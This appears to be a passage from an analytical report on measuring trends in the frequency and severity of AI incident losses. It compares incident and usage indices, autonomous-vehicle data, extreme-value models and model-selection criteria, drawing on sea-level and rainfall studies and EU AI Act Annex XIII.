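*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, published in July 2026, compares the growth of generative AI incidents with the growth of generative AI use. Its incident index averages four series: relevant entries in the AI Incident Database, OpenAI's disclosures about harmful content, Anthropic's disclosures about banned accounts and child-abuse material, and lawsuits. Its usage index combines ChatGPT's weekly users, Gemini's monthly users, messages to ChatGPT, tokens, and business spending on APIs, which counts twice. Each series is relative to its 2023 value, where one exists.

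By 2025, the incident index had risen to 3.77 times its 2023 level and the usage index to 19.26 times, so incidents per unit of use had fallen to about 20 percent of their 2023 level. Leaving out one series at a time gives values between 11 and 31 percent. This ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions that left out one or two series, and the exception relied on company disclosures with little data for 2023.

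These tests show that the decline doesn't depend on any one series, but they can't detect an error that several series share. For instance, businesses have reason to keep their AI failures quiet, so the incident series may miss a growing share of the harm. The incident index also combines very different events, such as an account that Anthropic banned before it did any damage and a lawsuit over a death.

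OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025, while messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by only about 12 percent. The actual rate of violations may have fallen further if OpenAI also got better at detecting them.

Mengesha and colleagues propose a method for including uncertainty about both quantities in the ratio. If each year's incident figure could be off by a factor of two in either direction and each usage figure by a factor of three, the 95 percent interval for the 2025 ratio would run from 3 to 123 percent of the 2023 level, so a small increase would be possible. These error sizes are illustrative, and errors that stay the same from year to year would cancel out.

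The series also has only three annual points, which is why the paper calls its analysis descriptive. Its lead author, Cristian Trout, works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which produced the indices and has a commercial interest in the insurance market that the paper recommends building. The paper discloses the weaknesses of the data, but its result is worth checking independently.

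The ratio doesn't measure severity, either. The paper bases its claim that the largest losses are growing mainly on a sequence of cases. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025, a solar company sued Google over false statements in Google's AI search results, which had allegedly cost the company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. The paper predicts that some of the wrongful-death suits now in progress will settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars each.

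Growth in the number of incidents would produce some of this pattern by itself. If serious incidents grew as fast as the incident index, the largest loss of 2025 would typically be 1.9 times that of 2023 with ξ at 0.5, and 4.9 times with ξ at 1.2. If that growth were steady, the largest loss would have a 37 percent chance of rising in both 2024 and 2025, compared with 17 percent if the number of incidents stayed constant.

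The increase from a refund to tens of millions of dollars is much too large for a greater number of incidents to explain. With ξ at 0.5, a maximum 1,000 times as large requires a million times as many incidents, and even with ξ at 1.2 it requires about 300 times as many. But Knight Capital had already lost more in 2012 than any of these cases is likely to cost, so the refund was not the largest AI loss of its time. The sequence is therefore stronger evidence of people using chatbots for more consequential things than of the tail of AI losses as a whole becoming heavier.

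### Autonomous vehicles

Autonomous vehicles provide a cleaner test because California publishes the miles they drive. Abraham and colleagues studied 75 incidents in the AI Incident Database between July 2014 and February 2025. Mileage was available from December 2020 to November 2024. In that period, the vehicles drove 23.4 million miles and the database recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The fitted rate fell by about half over those four years, but with a p-value of 0.274, the decline could easily be due to chance. The mileage covers only California, while some of the incidents happened elsewhere.

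Abraham and colleagues describe the monthly incident count as flat over the whole period, with a slope of 0.006 incidents a month (p = 0.775). They also weighted each incident 1, 3, 10 or 50 according to its severity rating and added up the weights for each month. This total rose by 0.011 a month (p = 0.078). They suggest that the number of incidents has stabilized while incidents may be becoming more serious.

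The ratings are a poor basis for this conclusion, as the researchers partly acknowledge. The field they used rates impact on national security, and no incident is at its highest level, even though the data include a fatal Tesla crash in 2016 and the death of a pedestrian struck by an Uber test vehicle in 2018. Only three incidents have a weight of 10. One is a Cruise robotaxi dragging a pedestrian, but the others are a problem with the navigation app Waze during wildfires and allegations that Tesla misrepresented its software.

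A monthly total of weights also rises when the number of incidents rises. Relative to their averages, the count grew by about 1.0 percent a month and the weighted total by about 0.8 percent. The average weight per incident therefore didn't increase, so the weighted trend is not evidence of growing severity.

The number of incidents may be rising. In a second model in the same paper, designed for count data, incidents rose by 44 percent every 37 months (p = 0.007). That is nearly the same slope as 0.006 incidents a month. By the usual formula, a slope of this size in these data should have a p-value below 0.01, so the reported p-value of 0.775 appears to be a mistake.

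Better ratings would help, but too few miles have been driven to study the most severe outcomes. Human drivers in the United States cause a little over one death per 100 million miles. At that rate, 23.4 million miles would produce about 0.3 deaths, so neither zero deaths nor one would be surprising. Lin and colleagues note that demonstrating a difference in rare, severe outcomes takes hundreds of millions of miles.

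### How wider use can raise severity

Deployment affects severity directly when one fault harms many users of the same system. Suppose 50,000 companies use the invoice-paying agent, and each has a 1 percent chance per year of a fault that costs it $20,000. If the faults are independent, about 500 companies lose money each year, and no incident costs more than $20,000. If all the faults come from a single flaw in the underlying model, there is a 1 percent chance each year that all 50,000 companies lose money together, for a total of $1 billion, although the average annual loss is still $10 million.

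If the number of companies then doubles, independent faults become twice as frequent and no more severe, as the offset assumes. The shared flaw becomes no more frequent, but its cost doubles to $2 billion. An analyst can allow for this by adding exposure to the equation for the scale parameter:

log σ = a + bx + η log E

Here η is 0 if wider use leaves the size of incidents unchanged and 1 if losses grow in proportion to use. For a shared fault, E should be the number of users who depend on the system that failed, since total use of AI includes many people the fault can't affect. The analyst also has to make sure the database records the event as one incident, because a separate entry for each company would show 50,000 small losses and no large one.

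In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* puts the US losses at tens of billions of dollars. The paper argues that AI agents are exposed to this kind of simultaneous failure in a way that human workers are not. An employee can fall for a fraudulent email, but a company's employees don't all acquire the same new weakness overnight.

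The size of a shared failure depends on how concentrated the market is. According to the same paper, three providers of foundation models account for over 80 percent of deployments. If they had equal shares, a fault at one of them could reach about 27 percent of all deployments, compared with 1 percent if 80 providers split the same business equally. Total use would be the same in both cases, so a provider's market share, or the number of organizations that rely on it, would be a better covariate for severity. Concentration may also have benefits, because a large provider can correct a flaw for all its customers at once.

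Agents can also cause correlated losses by interacting, for example when many trading agents react to each other's sales. Doubling the number of agents from 1,000 to 2,000 roughly quadruples the number of possible pairs, from about 500,000 to about 2 million. If harm arises from such interactions, the number of incidents could therefore more than double, and the coefficient of log E in the rate equation would then be greater than 1.

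Wider use can raise severity even without a shared fault if it extends to settings where mistakes cost more. Suppose that σ is $1 million in ordinary offices and $10 million in hospitals and power companies, with ξ at 0.5 in both. If all exceedances come from offices, about one in 2,550 costs more than $100 million. If 5 percent come from hospitals and power companies instead, about one in 560 does, and those settings account for almost 80 percent of losses above $100 million.

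This can happen even if total use stays the same, so an analyst needs exposure figures for each setting. The stage of adoption also matters. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports, based on anecdotal evidence from the underwriting company's partners, that a business's use of AI typically jumps when it moves from a pilot to production. The number of opportunities for error and the cost of each error could then both rise within the same few months.

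## Whether incident records can tell the indices apart

Most measures of AI progress have risen over the same few years. They are therefore collinear, meaning they move together too closely for the data to separate their effects. If serious incidents get worse over the same period, almost any rising index will seem to explain the change.

### Indices that rise together

Both an Epoch AI score and a METR 50 percent time horizon exist for these four models:

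| Model | Release | ECI | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 3.5 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.6 | 719 minutes |

The correlation between ECI and the logarithm of the time horizon is 0.998, and each correlates at least as strongly with the release month. These correlations are based on only four points, and only the last horizon includes METR's March 2026 correction. But if the correction had lowered the horizons of o3 and GPT-5 by a fifth, the correlation would still be 0.99.

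ECI and time horizons both measure capability, but a severity trend would correlate just as well with anything else that rose steadily between 2023 and 2026. Slater and colleagues call such matches between unrelated quantities "nonsense correlations".

Suppose σ is $1 million in incidents involving GPT-4 and doubles with every 14 points of ECI. An analyst who doesn't know this could instead fit the logarithm of σ as a straight line in the logarithm of the time horizon, or in the release month:

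| Model | True σ | Best fit using time horizon | Best fit using release month |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $1.00 million | $1.02 million | $1.00 million |
| o3 | $2.87 million | $2.76 million | $2.85 million |
| GPT-5 | $3.31 million | $3.24 million | $3.37 million |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $4.37 million | $4.56 million | $4.33 million |

The wrong covariates are off by at most about 4 percent. Including both ECI and the time horizon in the equation makes their effects harder to separate, because their correlation is 0.998. The standard error of each coefficient is about 17 times as large as it would be if the two were uncorrelated, and making up for that would take about 300 times as many incidents.

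The choice of index hardly matters for describing past incidents, but it matters more for forecasts because the indices may not keep rising together. With ECI as the index, σ quadruples in two years if ECI rises by 14 points a year. In the fit above, each doubling of the time horizon multiplies σ by 1.22. At that rate, σ grows 5-fold over the same two years if METR's trend since 2024 continues, and 2.1-fold if the horizon returns to its trend since 2019.

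### Likelihood, AIC, BIC and held-out prediction

The simplest way to compare two fitted models is by their log-likelihoods, which add up across incidents. If one model's log-likelihood is higher by 1, the recorded losses are about 2.7 times as probable under that model as under the other. In the example above, with ξ at 0.5, about 4,000 threshold exceedances, spread evenly over the four AI models, would give the correct ECI model an expected lead of 1 over the time-horizon model. The same lead over the release-month model would require nearly 40,000.

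Extra parameters can only improve the fit to past data, even if they describe nothing but noise. Wong, Torline and Zhang (2020), in *Evidence for increasing frequency of extreme coastal sea levels*, allow for this with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Faulkner and colleagues used for floods, and the similar Akaike information criterion (AIC):

AIC = 2k − 2 log L

BIC = k log N − 2 log L

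Here L is the model's maximum likelihood, k is the number of estimated parameters, and N is the number of data points. Lower scores are better. BIC penalizes each parameter more heavily than AIC when there are eight or more data points.

Suppose an analyst has 100 exceedances, and letting σ depend on ECI adds one parameter and raises the log-likelihood by 1.8. AIC changes by 2 − 3.6 = −1.6, and BIC changes by 4.6 − 3.6 = +1.0. Lower values are better for both, so the analyst would keep ECI under AIC but drop it under BIC.

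This disagreement concerns whether to include an index at all. If five models each have one index acting on σ, they have the same number of parameters and therefore equal penalties, so AIC and BIC rank the indices in the same order. The order can change when the models differ in size. Coding autonomy as five levels and estimating each step separately takes four parameters instead of one. With 100 exceedances, the three additional parameters add 6 points to AIC but 13.8 to BIC, so a clumsy way of coding autonomy could determine which index ranks first.

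The CEVE 543 course notes *Model Selection* (2025) recommend BIC when the analyst believes the true model is among the candidates and wants to identify it. That belief is hard to hold here because severity probably depends on permissions, use and safeguards as well as capability. If so, every model with a single index is wrong, and the realistic aim is to find one that predicts well.

Held-out prediction tests this directly by fitting each model to part of the record and scoring it on the rest. *Non-stationarities in extreme hourly precipitation over the Piave Basin, northern Italy* (2025) compares covariates for extreme rainfall by repeating this with different parts left out. Letting ξ vary smoothly with distance from the coast substantially improved the scores over a constant ξ. This is encouraging because ξ is usually hard to model with covariates, but distance from the coast varies between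 places on the same day, while a frontier index has the same value for every incident that day.

Which incidents the analyst holds out also matters. If they are chosen at random, any smooth rising index will do well, because the remaining incidents from the same months show how severe incidents were at the time. Holding out the most recent year is a harder and more relevant test, but it leaves few incidents to score. Suppose one index predicts a σ of $4 million for that year, another predicts $5 million, and one of the two is exactly right. With 30 held-out exceedances and ξ at 0.5, the correct forecast would score better only about two times in three.

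### Sea levels and rainfall

Wong, Torline and Zhang used far longer records to try to choose between covariates. They studied extreme sea levels at 36 tide gauges on the East and Gulf Coasts of the United States, each with 18 to 105 years of usable data. Their four covariates were the date, global temperature, global sea level and the North Atlantic Oscillation, a pattern of air pressure that affects winter storms. For each covariate, they let every combination of the rate, scale and shape vary with it, which gives 29 models, including the one in which nothing varies.

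The best covariate, if any, depended on the score. By likelihood alone, a model with a covariate was best at every gauge. With AIC, the results for the generalized Pareto models were mixed. With BIC, the best model had no covariate. With a fourth score, which also takes into account how plausible the parameter values are given estimates from 27 gauges, temperature was most often the best covariate.

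Letting the rate vary improved that fourth score at all 36 gauges, whichever covariate Wong and colleagues used. They take this as strong evidence against a constant rate, but the score depends on the units of the rate because it adds the logarithm of a probability density. That logarithm can be well above zero when the rate's values are tiny, as they are here because the rate is measured in exceedances per day. If the plausible effects on the rate had a standard deviation of 0.003 exceedances a day, including an effect near the center of that range would improve the score by 4.9 points even if the effect explained nothing. An analyst of AI incidents who used this score could make an index look better by changing the units of the rate.

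Wong and colleagues also warn that reporting only the winning model leaves out how narrowly it won. At the Chesapeake Bay Bridge Tunnel in Virginia, the AIC values of the models for annual maximum sea levels ranged only from 549.79 to 550.42, which is practically a tie. They also found that the most complicated generalized Pareto model, in which rate, scale and shape all vary, was more likely to win at gauges with short records than at those with long ones. They had expected the opposite, and concluded that more data helps rule out poor models. The AI incident record is shorter than most of the gauge records they counted as short.

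Rainfall data show another problem with picking the best-fitting model. Yeğin, Körpınar and colleagues (2023), in *Non-stationary GEV Modeling of Precipitation Extremes*, fitted 31 models, 30 with covariates and one without, to the yearly rainfall maxima at each of 53 weather stations in Turkey from 1976 to 2005. At each station they used AIC to choose the best model with covariates, then tested whether it fitted significantly better than the one without. It did at 26 of the 53 stations. At those 26, the chosen model included the North Atlantic Oscillation at 13, the year at 12, the temperature on the day of the heaviest rain at 5, and the number of warm days at 3, with some models including two covariates.

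A 10 percent cut-off would have raised the number of stations with a covariate from 26 to 38, because 12 of the 27 stations without a significant improvement had p-values between 0.05 and 0.10. The test also makes no allowance for the other models considered. If 30 useless models were independent, at least one would pass a 5 percent test 79 percent of the time. The real models overlap, so the true figure is lower, but it is still well above 5 percent. An analyst who tries five AI indices, each with several transformations and thresholds, runs the same risk and should report every model tried.

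Near-ties matter most when the tied models make different forecasts. *Non-stationary analysis of extreme precipitation over Spain* (2024) presents models with similar AIC but different structures, and their projected variances appear to move in opposite directions. Some covariates also go outside their historical range in the projections. Forecasts from an AI index nearly always have this problem, because the next generation of AI models is expected to exceed all previous index values.

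### Averaging over indices

An analyst who can't choose between indices can keep them all and weight each model by how probable the data make it. Wong (2018), in *An Integration and Assessment of Multiple Covariates of Nonstationary Storm Surge*, did this for the tide gauge at Norfolk, Virginia, with 86 years of data and the same four covariates. The method, Bayesian model averaging, gives each model M a starting probability and updates it:

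weight of M ∝ (probability of the data under M) × (starting probability of M)

The model weights add up to 1. The probability of the data under M is an average over all plausible parameter values, so a model that fits well only when many parameters have precise values gets a lower weight.

Each covariate had three models, in which it affected the rate alone, both the rate and the scale, or all three parameters. Including the constant model, there were 13 models, and Wong gave each the same starting probability.

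| Covariate | Starting weight | Final weight |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 0.231 | 0.210 |
| Temperature | 0.231 | 0.187 |
| Sea level | 0.231 | 0.187 |
| North Atlantic Oscillation | 0.231 | 0.188 |
| None | 0.077 | 0.228 |

After 86 years of measurements, the weights of the four covariates were almost as even as at the start, but the covariates still produced different forecasts. The median estimate of the storm surge with a 1 in 100 chance of occurring in 2065 was 2.16 meters with the North Atlantic Oscillation and 2.37 meters with sea level, compared with 2.13 meters in the constant model.

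The data tripled the constant model's weight, from 8 percent to 23 percent, but Wong concludes from the low final weight that analysts should allow for change. If Wong had given the constant model half of the starting probability and the other 12 models the rest, the constant model would have finished at about 78 percent. The starting probabilities would matter at least as much for AI incidents, because their record is short.

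For AI incidents, the analyst should average the models' predicted chances of a large loss. Suppose a model without an index puts the chance that an exceedance costs more than $100 million at 1 in 2,550, one with ECI puts it at 1 in 900, and one with autonomy puts it at 1 in 400. With weights of 40, 30 and 30 percent, the average is about 1 in 810. This average reflects the uncertainty about which model is right better than any single prediction does, provided the analyst also reports how far apart the three are.

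Averaging can't make up for a poor list of candidates. If an analyst gives equal starting weights to training compute, ECI, time horizon and autonomy, three-quarters of the weight goes to measures of capability or its inputs, because researchers have invented more of them. The analyst can avoid this by giving capability and autonomy half each, then dividing capability's half between its three measures. Averaging also doesn't help if all the candidates omit the same cause of harm. The model also treats Wong's covariates as exact numbers, so the result leaves out uncertainty about their future values.

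A high weight doesn't mean that an index causes severity either. Wong stresses that a covariate can be a useful indicator even if something unknown drives both it and the storm surges. Such an indicator is good enough for a forecast as long as the relationship lasts. But a company deciding whether to require approval for its agent's payments needs to know the effect of the approval itself, which a model weight doesn't measure.

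### Data that could separate the indices

The most useful incidents are those for which the indices predict different severities. Incidents involving GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are an example, because GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks but probably used less training compute. Suppose a new model has one-tenth of an older model's compute but scores 10 ECI points higher. If σ doubles with each tenfold increase in compute, the new model's σ should be half the older model's. If σ doubles with every 14 ECI points, it should be 1.6 times the older model's. These predictions differ by a factor of 3.3, so about 17 exceedances involving each model would be enough to tell them apart. Thousands are needed when the indices rise together.

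Comparing incidents from different models in use on the same date can separate the effect of capability from that of time, because press interest, reporting rules and the economy are the same for two incidents in the same month. GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.5 Pro are 18 ECI points apart, so σ should be about 2.4 times as large for Pro under the same assumption. Detecting that difference would take about 30 exceedances from each model. The comparison wouldn't separate ECI from time horizon, since Pro probably has the higher value of both. Differences in use could also bias it, since people may pay for the stronger model because they have more consequential work for it.

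A staggered rollout removes some of these differences between users. Suppose a developer releases an agent to half of its business customers in January and to the other half in July. By June, σ has risen from $1 million to $1.8 million in the first group and to $1.2 million in the second. The second group didn't have the agent, so its 20 percent rise reflects whatever changed for everyone. Dividing 1.8 by 1.2 suggests that the agent raised σ by 50 percent. This estimate is valid only if σ would have risen by the same percentage in both groups without the agent. If the developer starts with its most careful customers, the agent will look safer than it is. Choosing the order by lottery avoids this problem.

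The effect of autonomy is easiest to isolate when companies run the same model with different permissions, because differences in severity can't then come from training compute, ECI or time horizon. To isolate the effect of capability, losses can be compared before and after a company replaces the model behind its invoice-paying agent but keeps the same spending limit and approval rules. Any change in losses then has more to do with capability than with autonomy, although employees may check a better model's work less carefully.

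News reports seldom contain enough detail for these comparisons. An insurer could collect that detail by asking, with each claim, which model version the company was running, when it began using that version, and who had to approve the model's actions. To compare how often losses occur as well as how large they are, the insurer would need the same details for deployments without losses.

### Missing safeguards

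Safeguards can make the wrong index look best, as well as hide part of capability's effect. Suppose σ doubles when a company switches to a newer model, doubles when nobody has to approve the agent's actions, and halves when the developer adds a monitor that stops suspicious payments. The developer adds the monitor only to the newer model.

| Deployment | σ without the monitor | σ in the record |
|---|---|---|
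| Older model, approval required | $1 million | $1 million |
| Older model, no approval | $2 million | $2 million |
| Newer model, approval required | $2 million | $1 million |
| Newer model, no approval | $4 million | $2 million |

In the record, severity varies only with approval, not with the model. An autonomy index would therefore do better than a capability index on likelihood, AIC, BIC and held-out prediction, and more incidents would only make that result look more certain.

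The general rule for a missing variable explains the result:

fitted effect = true effect + (effect of safeguards × change in safeguards per unit of the index)

In doublings of σ, this is 1 + (−1 × 1) = 0. The bias can also hide the effect of autonomy. If companies stop requiring approval only after installing a good monitor, removing approval will seem harmless.

Adding a yes-or-no covariate for the monitor doesn't solve the problem in this example, because every newer model has a monitor and no older one does, which makes the two covariates perfectly collinear. The analyst needs some newer models without the monitor, such as open-weight models whose users have removed it, or incidents in which the monitor failed. There may be few of these, but each would reveal more about the effect of capability than another incident in which the monitor worked.

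### A combined model

The indices don't have to compete for a single place in the model, because they describe different steps on the way to harm. A model can put deployment in the rate and both capability and autonomy in the scale:

log λ = log E + c + rt

log σ = a + bx + wu

ξ = constant

Here E is exposure, entered as an offset, and t is the date, included to allow for gradual changes in reporting. For each incident, x is the ECI of the implicated model, and u is 1 if nobody had to approve the system's actions and 0 otherwise. The analyst has to estimate the parameters c, r, a, b, w and ξ.

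With b at 0.05 and w at 0.69, an incident involving GPT-5 without approval would have a σ about 6.7 times as large as one involving GPT-4 with approval. Capability accounts for a factor of 3.3 and the missing approval for a factor of 2. The date appears only in the rate, so any trend in the size of losses appears in the model as an effect of capability or permissions. Adding the date to the equation for σ would be a useful check only if the AI models involved in incidents vary enough on any given date.

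Six parameters is a modest number, but earlier sections gave good reasons for adding more:

| Version of the model | Added parameters | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Model above | | 6 |
| Capability also affects the rate | 1 | 7 |
| Separate a and b for misuse and accidents | 2 | 9 |
| Separate ξ for three types of incident | 2 | 11 |
| Wider use can raise σ through shared faults | 1 | 12 |
| Yes-or-no covariate for safeguards | 1 | 13 |

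Even the smallest version needs a larger number of severe incidents than the public record seems to contain. Suppose half of the exceedances involve a model one unit more capable than the rest, half involve a system with no approval step, and each of these differences doubles σ. If capability and autonomy were unrelated and all incidents shared a ξ of 0.5, the analyst would need about 67 exceedances for each effect to be twice its standard error. If people give more capable models more autonomy, so that the two have a correlation of 0.8, the number rises to about 185. With the same correlation and a tail as heavy as the one Henderson and colleagues found for cyber losses, where ξ is 1.2, it rises to about 315.

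By comparison, the MIT tracker's export contained 10 incidents with the highest rating for direct financial harm. With 10 exceedances, even if capability and autonomy were unrelated, the 95 percent interval for each effect would run from about a sixth of the estimated factor to about six times it. An estimated doubling of σ would then be consistent with anything from a two-thirds reduction to a 12-fold increase. Those 10 incidents also have ratings instead of amounts for their financial losses.

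Information from elsewhere can partly make up for a short record. Wong and colleagues used estimates from 27 tide gauges to judge which parameter values were plausible at the others. Someone modeling AI incidents could similarly take a range for ξ from cyber and operational losses. That would leave more of the scarce data for estimating b and w, though nobody knows whether the tail of AI losses is similar to the tails of those losses.

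Another option is to pool related types of incident, as hydrologists do when they fit one model to many sites and let the sites share some parameters. Bader (2016), in *Automated, Efficient, and Practical Extreme Value Analysis with Environmental Applications*, tested alternatives to maximum likelihood for fitting such models when covariates affect the extremes. In simulations, two of them gave more precise estimates for short records. A model of AI incidents could use a separate a for each of fraud, software failures and vehicle crashes, with a shared w. But if approval matters much more for software than for vehicles, the shared w would be wrong for both.

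### The criteria in Annex XIII

The EU AI Act also combines several measures. Besides setting the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the Act lets the European Commission designate a smaller model as one with systemic risk. Annex XIII lists seven criteria for this decision:

| Criterion in Annex XIII | Closest candidate index |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Training compute |
| Quality or size of the dataset | Training compute |
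| Computation used for training, or estimates of its cost, time or energy use | Training compute |
| Types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences | None |
| Benchmarks and evaluations, including autonomy, scalability and access to tools | Benchmark scores and autonomy |
| Reach in the EU market, presumed high at 10,000 registered business users | Deployment |
| Number of registered end users | Deployment |

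The list mostly overlaps with the five indices, and three of its seven entries (parameters, data and compute) concern the inputs to training. Parameters and data largely determine compute, so a statistical model that included all three would have severe collinearity. Collinearity matters less to the Commission, which can weigh the criteria case by case and doesn't have to estimate a separate effect for each.

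The criterion on input and output types is a useful addition because none of the five indices distinguishes a voice generator from a language model.

The Annex groups autonomy with benchmark results, as a property of the model. That makes sense for a regulator assessing a model before anyone knows how companies will use it, but modeling severity requires knowing how much autonomy the deployer granted. The Annex's criteria for reach also count users without measuring how much they use the model.

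The Annex doesn't name time horizons, although the Commission could consider them as evaluations. It doesn't list safeguards or past incidents at all. A regulator asking what a model might do if its safeguards failed could reasonably leave them out, but an analyst fitting recorded losses has to account for them because those losses happened with whatever safeguards were in place.

### The five indices compared

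| Index | Can outsiders measure it well? | Is it comparable across developers? | Does it track the causes of large harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Covers old systems and has no ceiling, but the leading closed models lack official figures | The unit is the same, but equal compute can mean very different capability | Weakly, because better training methods, permissions and safeguards all come between compute and harm |
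| Combined benchmark scores | Fairly well for language models since 2023, but not for most deepfake tools | Better than the other indices, although test software and safety filters affect scores | Probably better for misuse than for accidents, because scores ignore how costly a failure is |
| Task time horizon | Well up to about 16 hours, but only for a small number of models | Good among the models METR tests | Plausibly for coding agents and cyberattacks, with little reason to expect it elsewhere |
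| Level of autonomy | Poorly from news reports, better from deployers' logs | Only if coders apply the same questions to every system | Most directly for accidents involving agents, hardly at all for deepfake fraud |
| Scale of deployment | Well for miles driven, poorly for most other uses | Poor, because companies count users and activity differently | Mainly the number of incidents, and severity when many users share a fault or use spreads to riskier settings |
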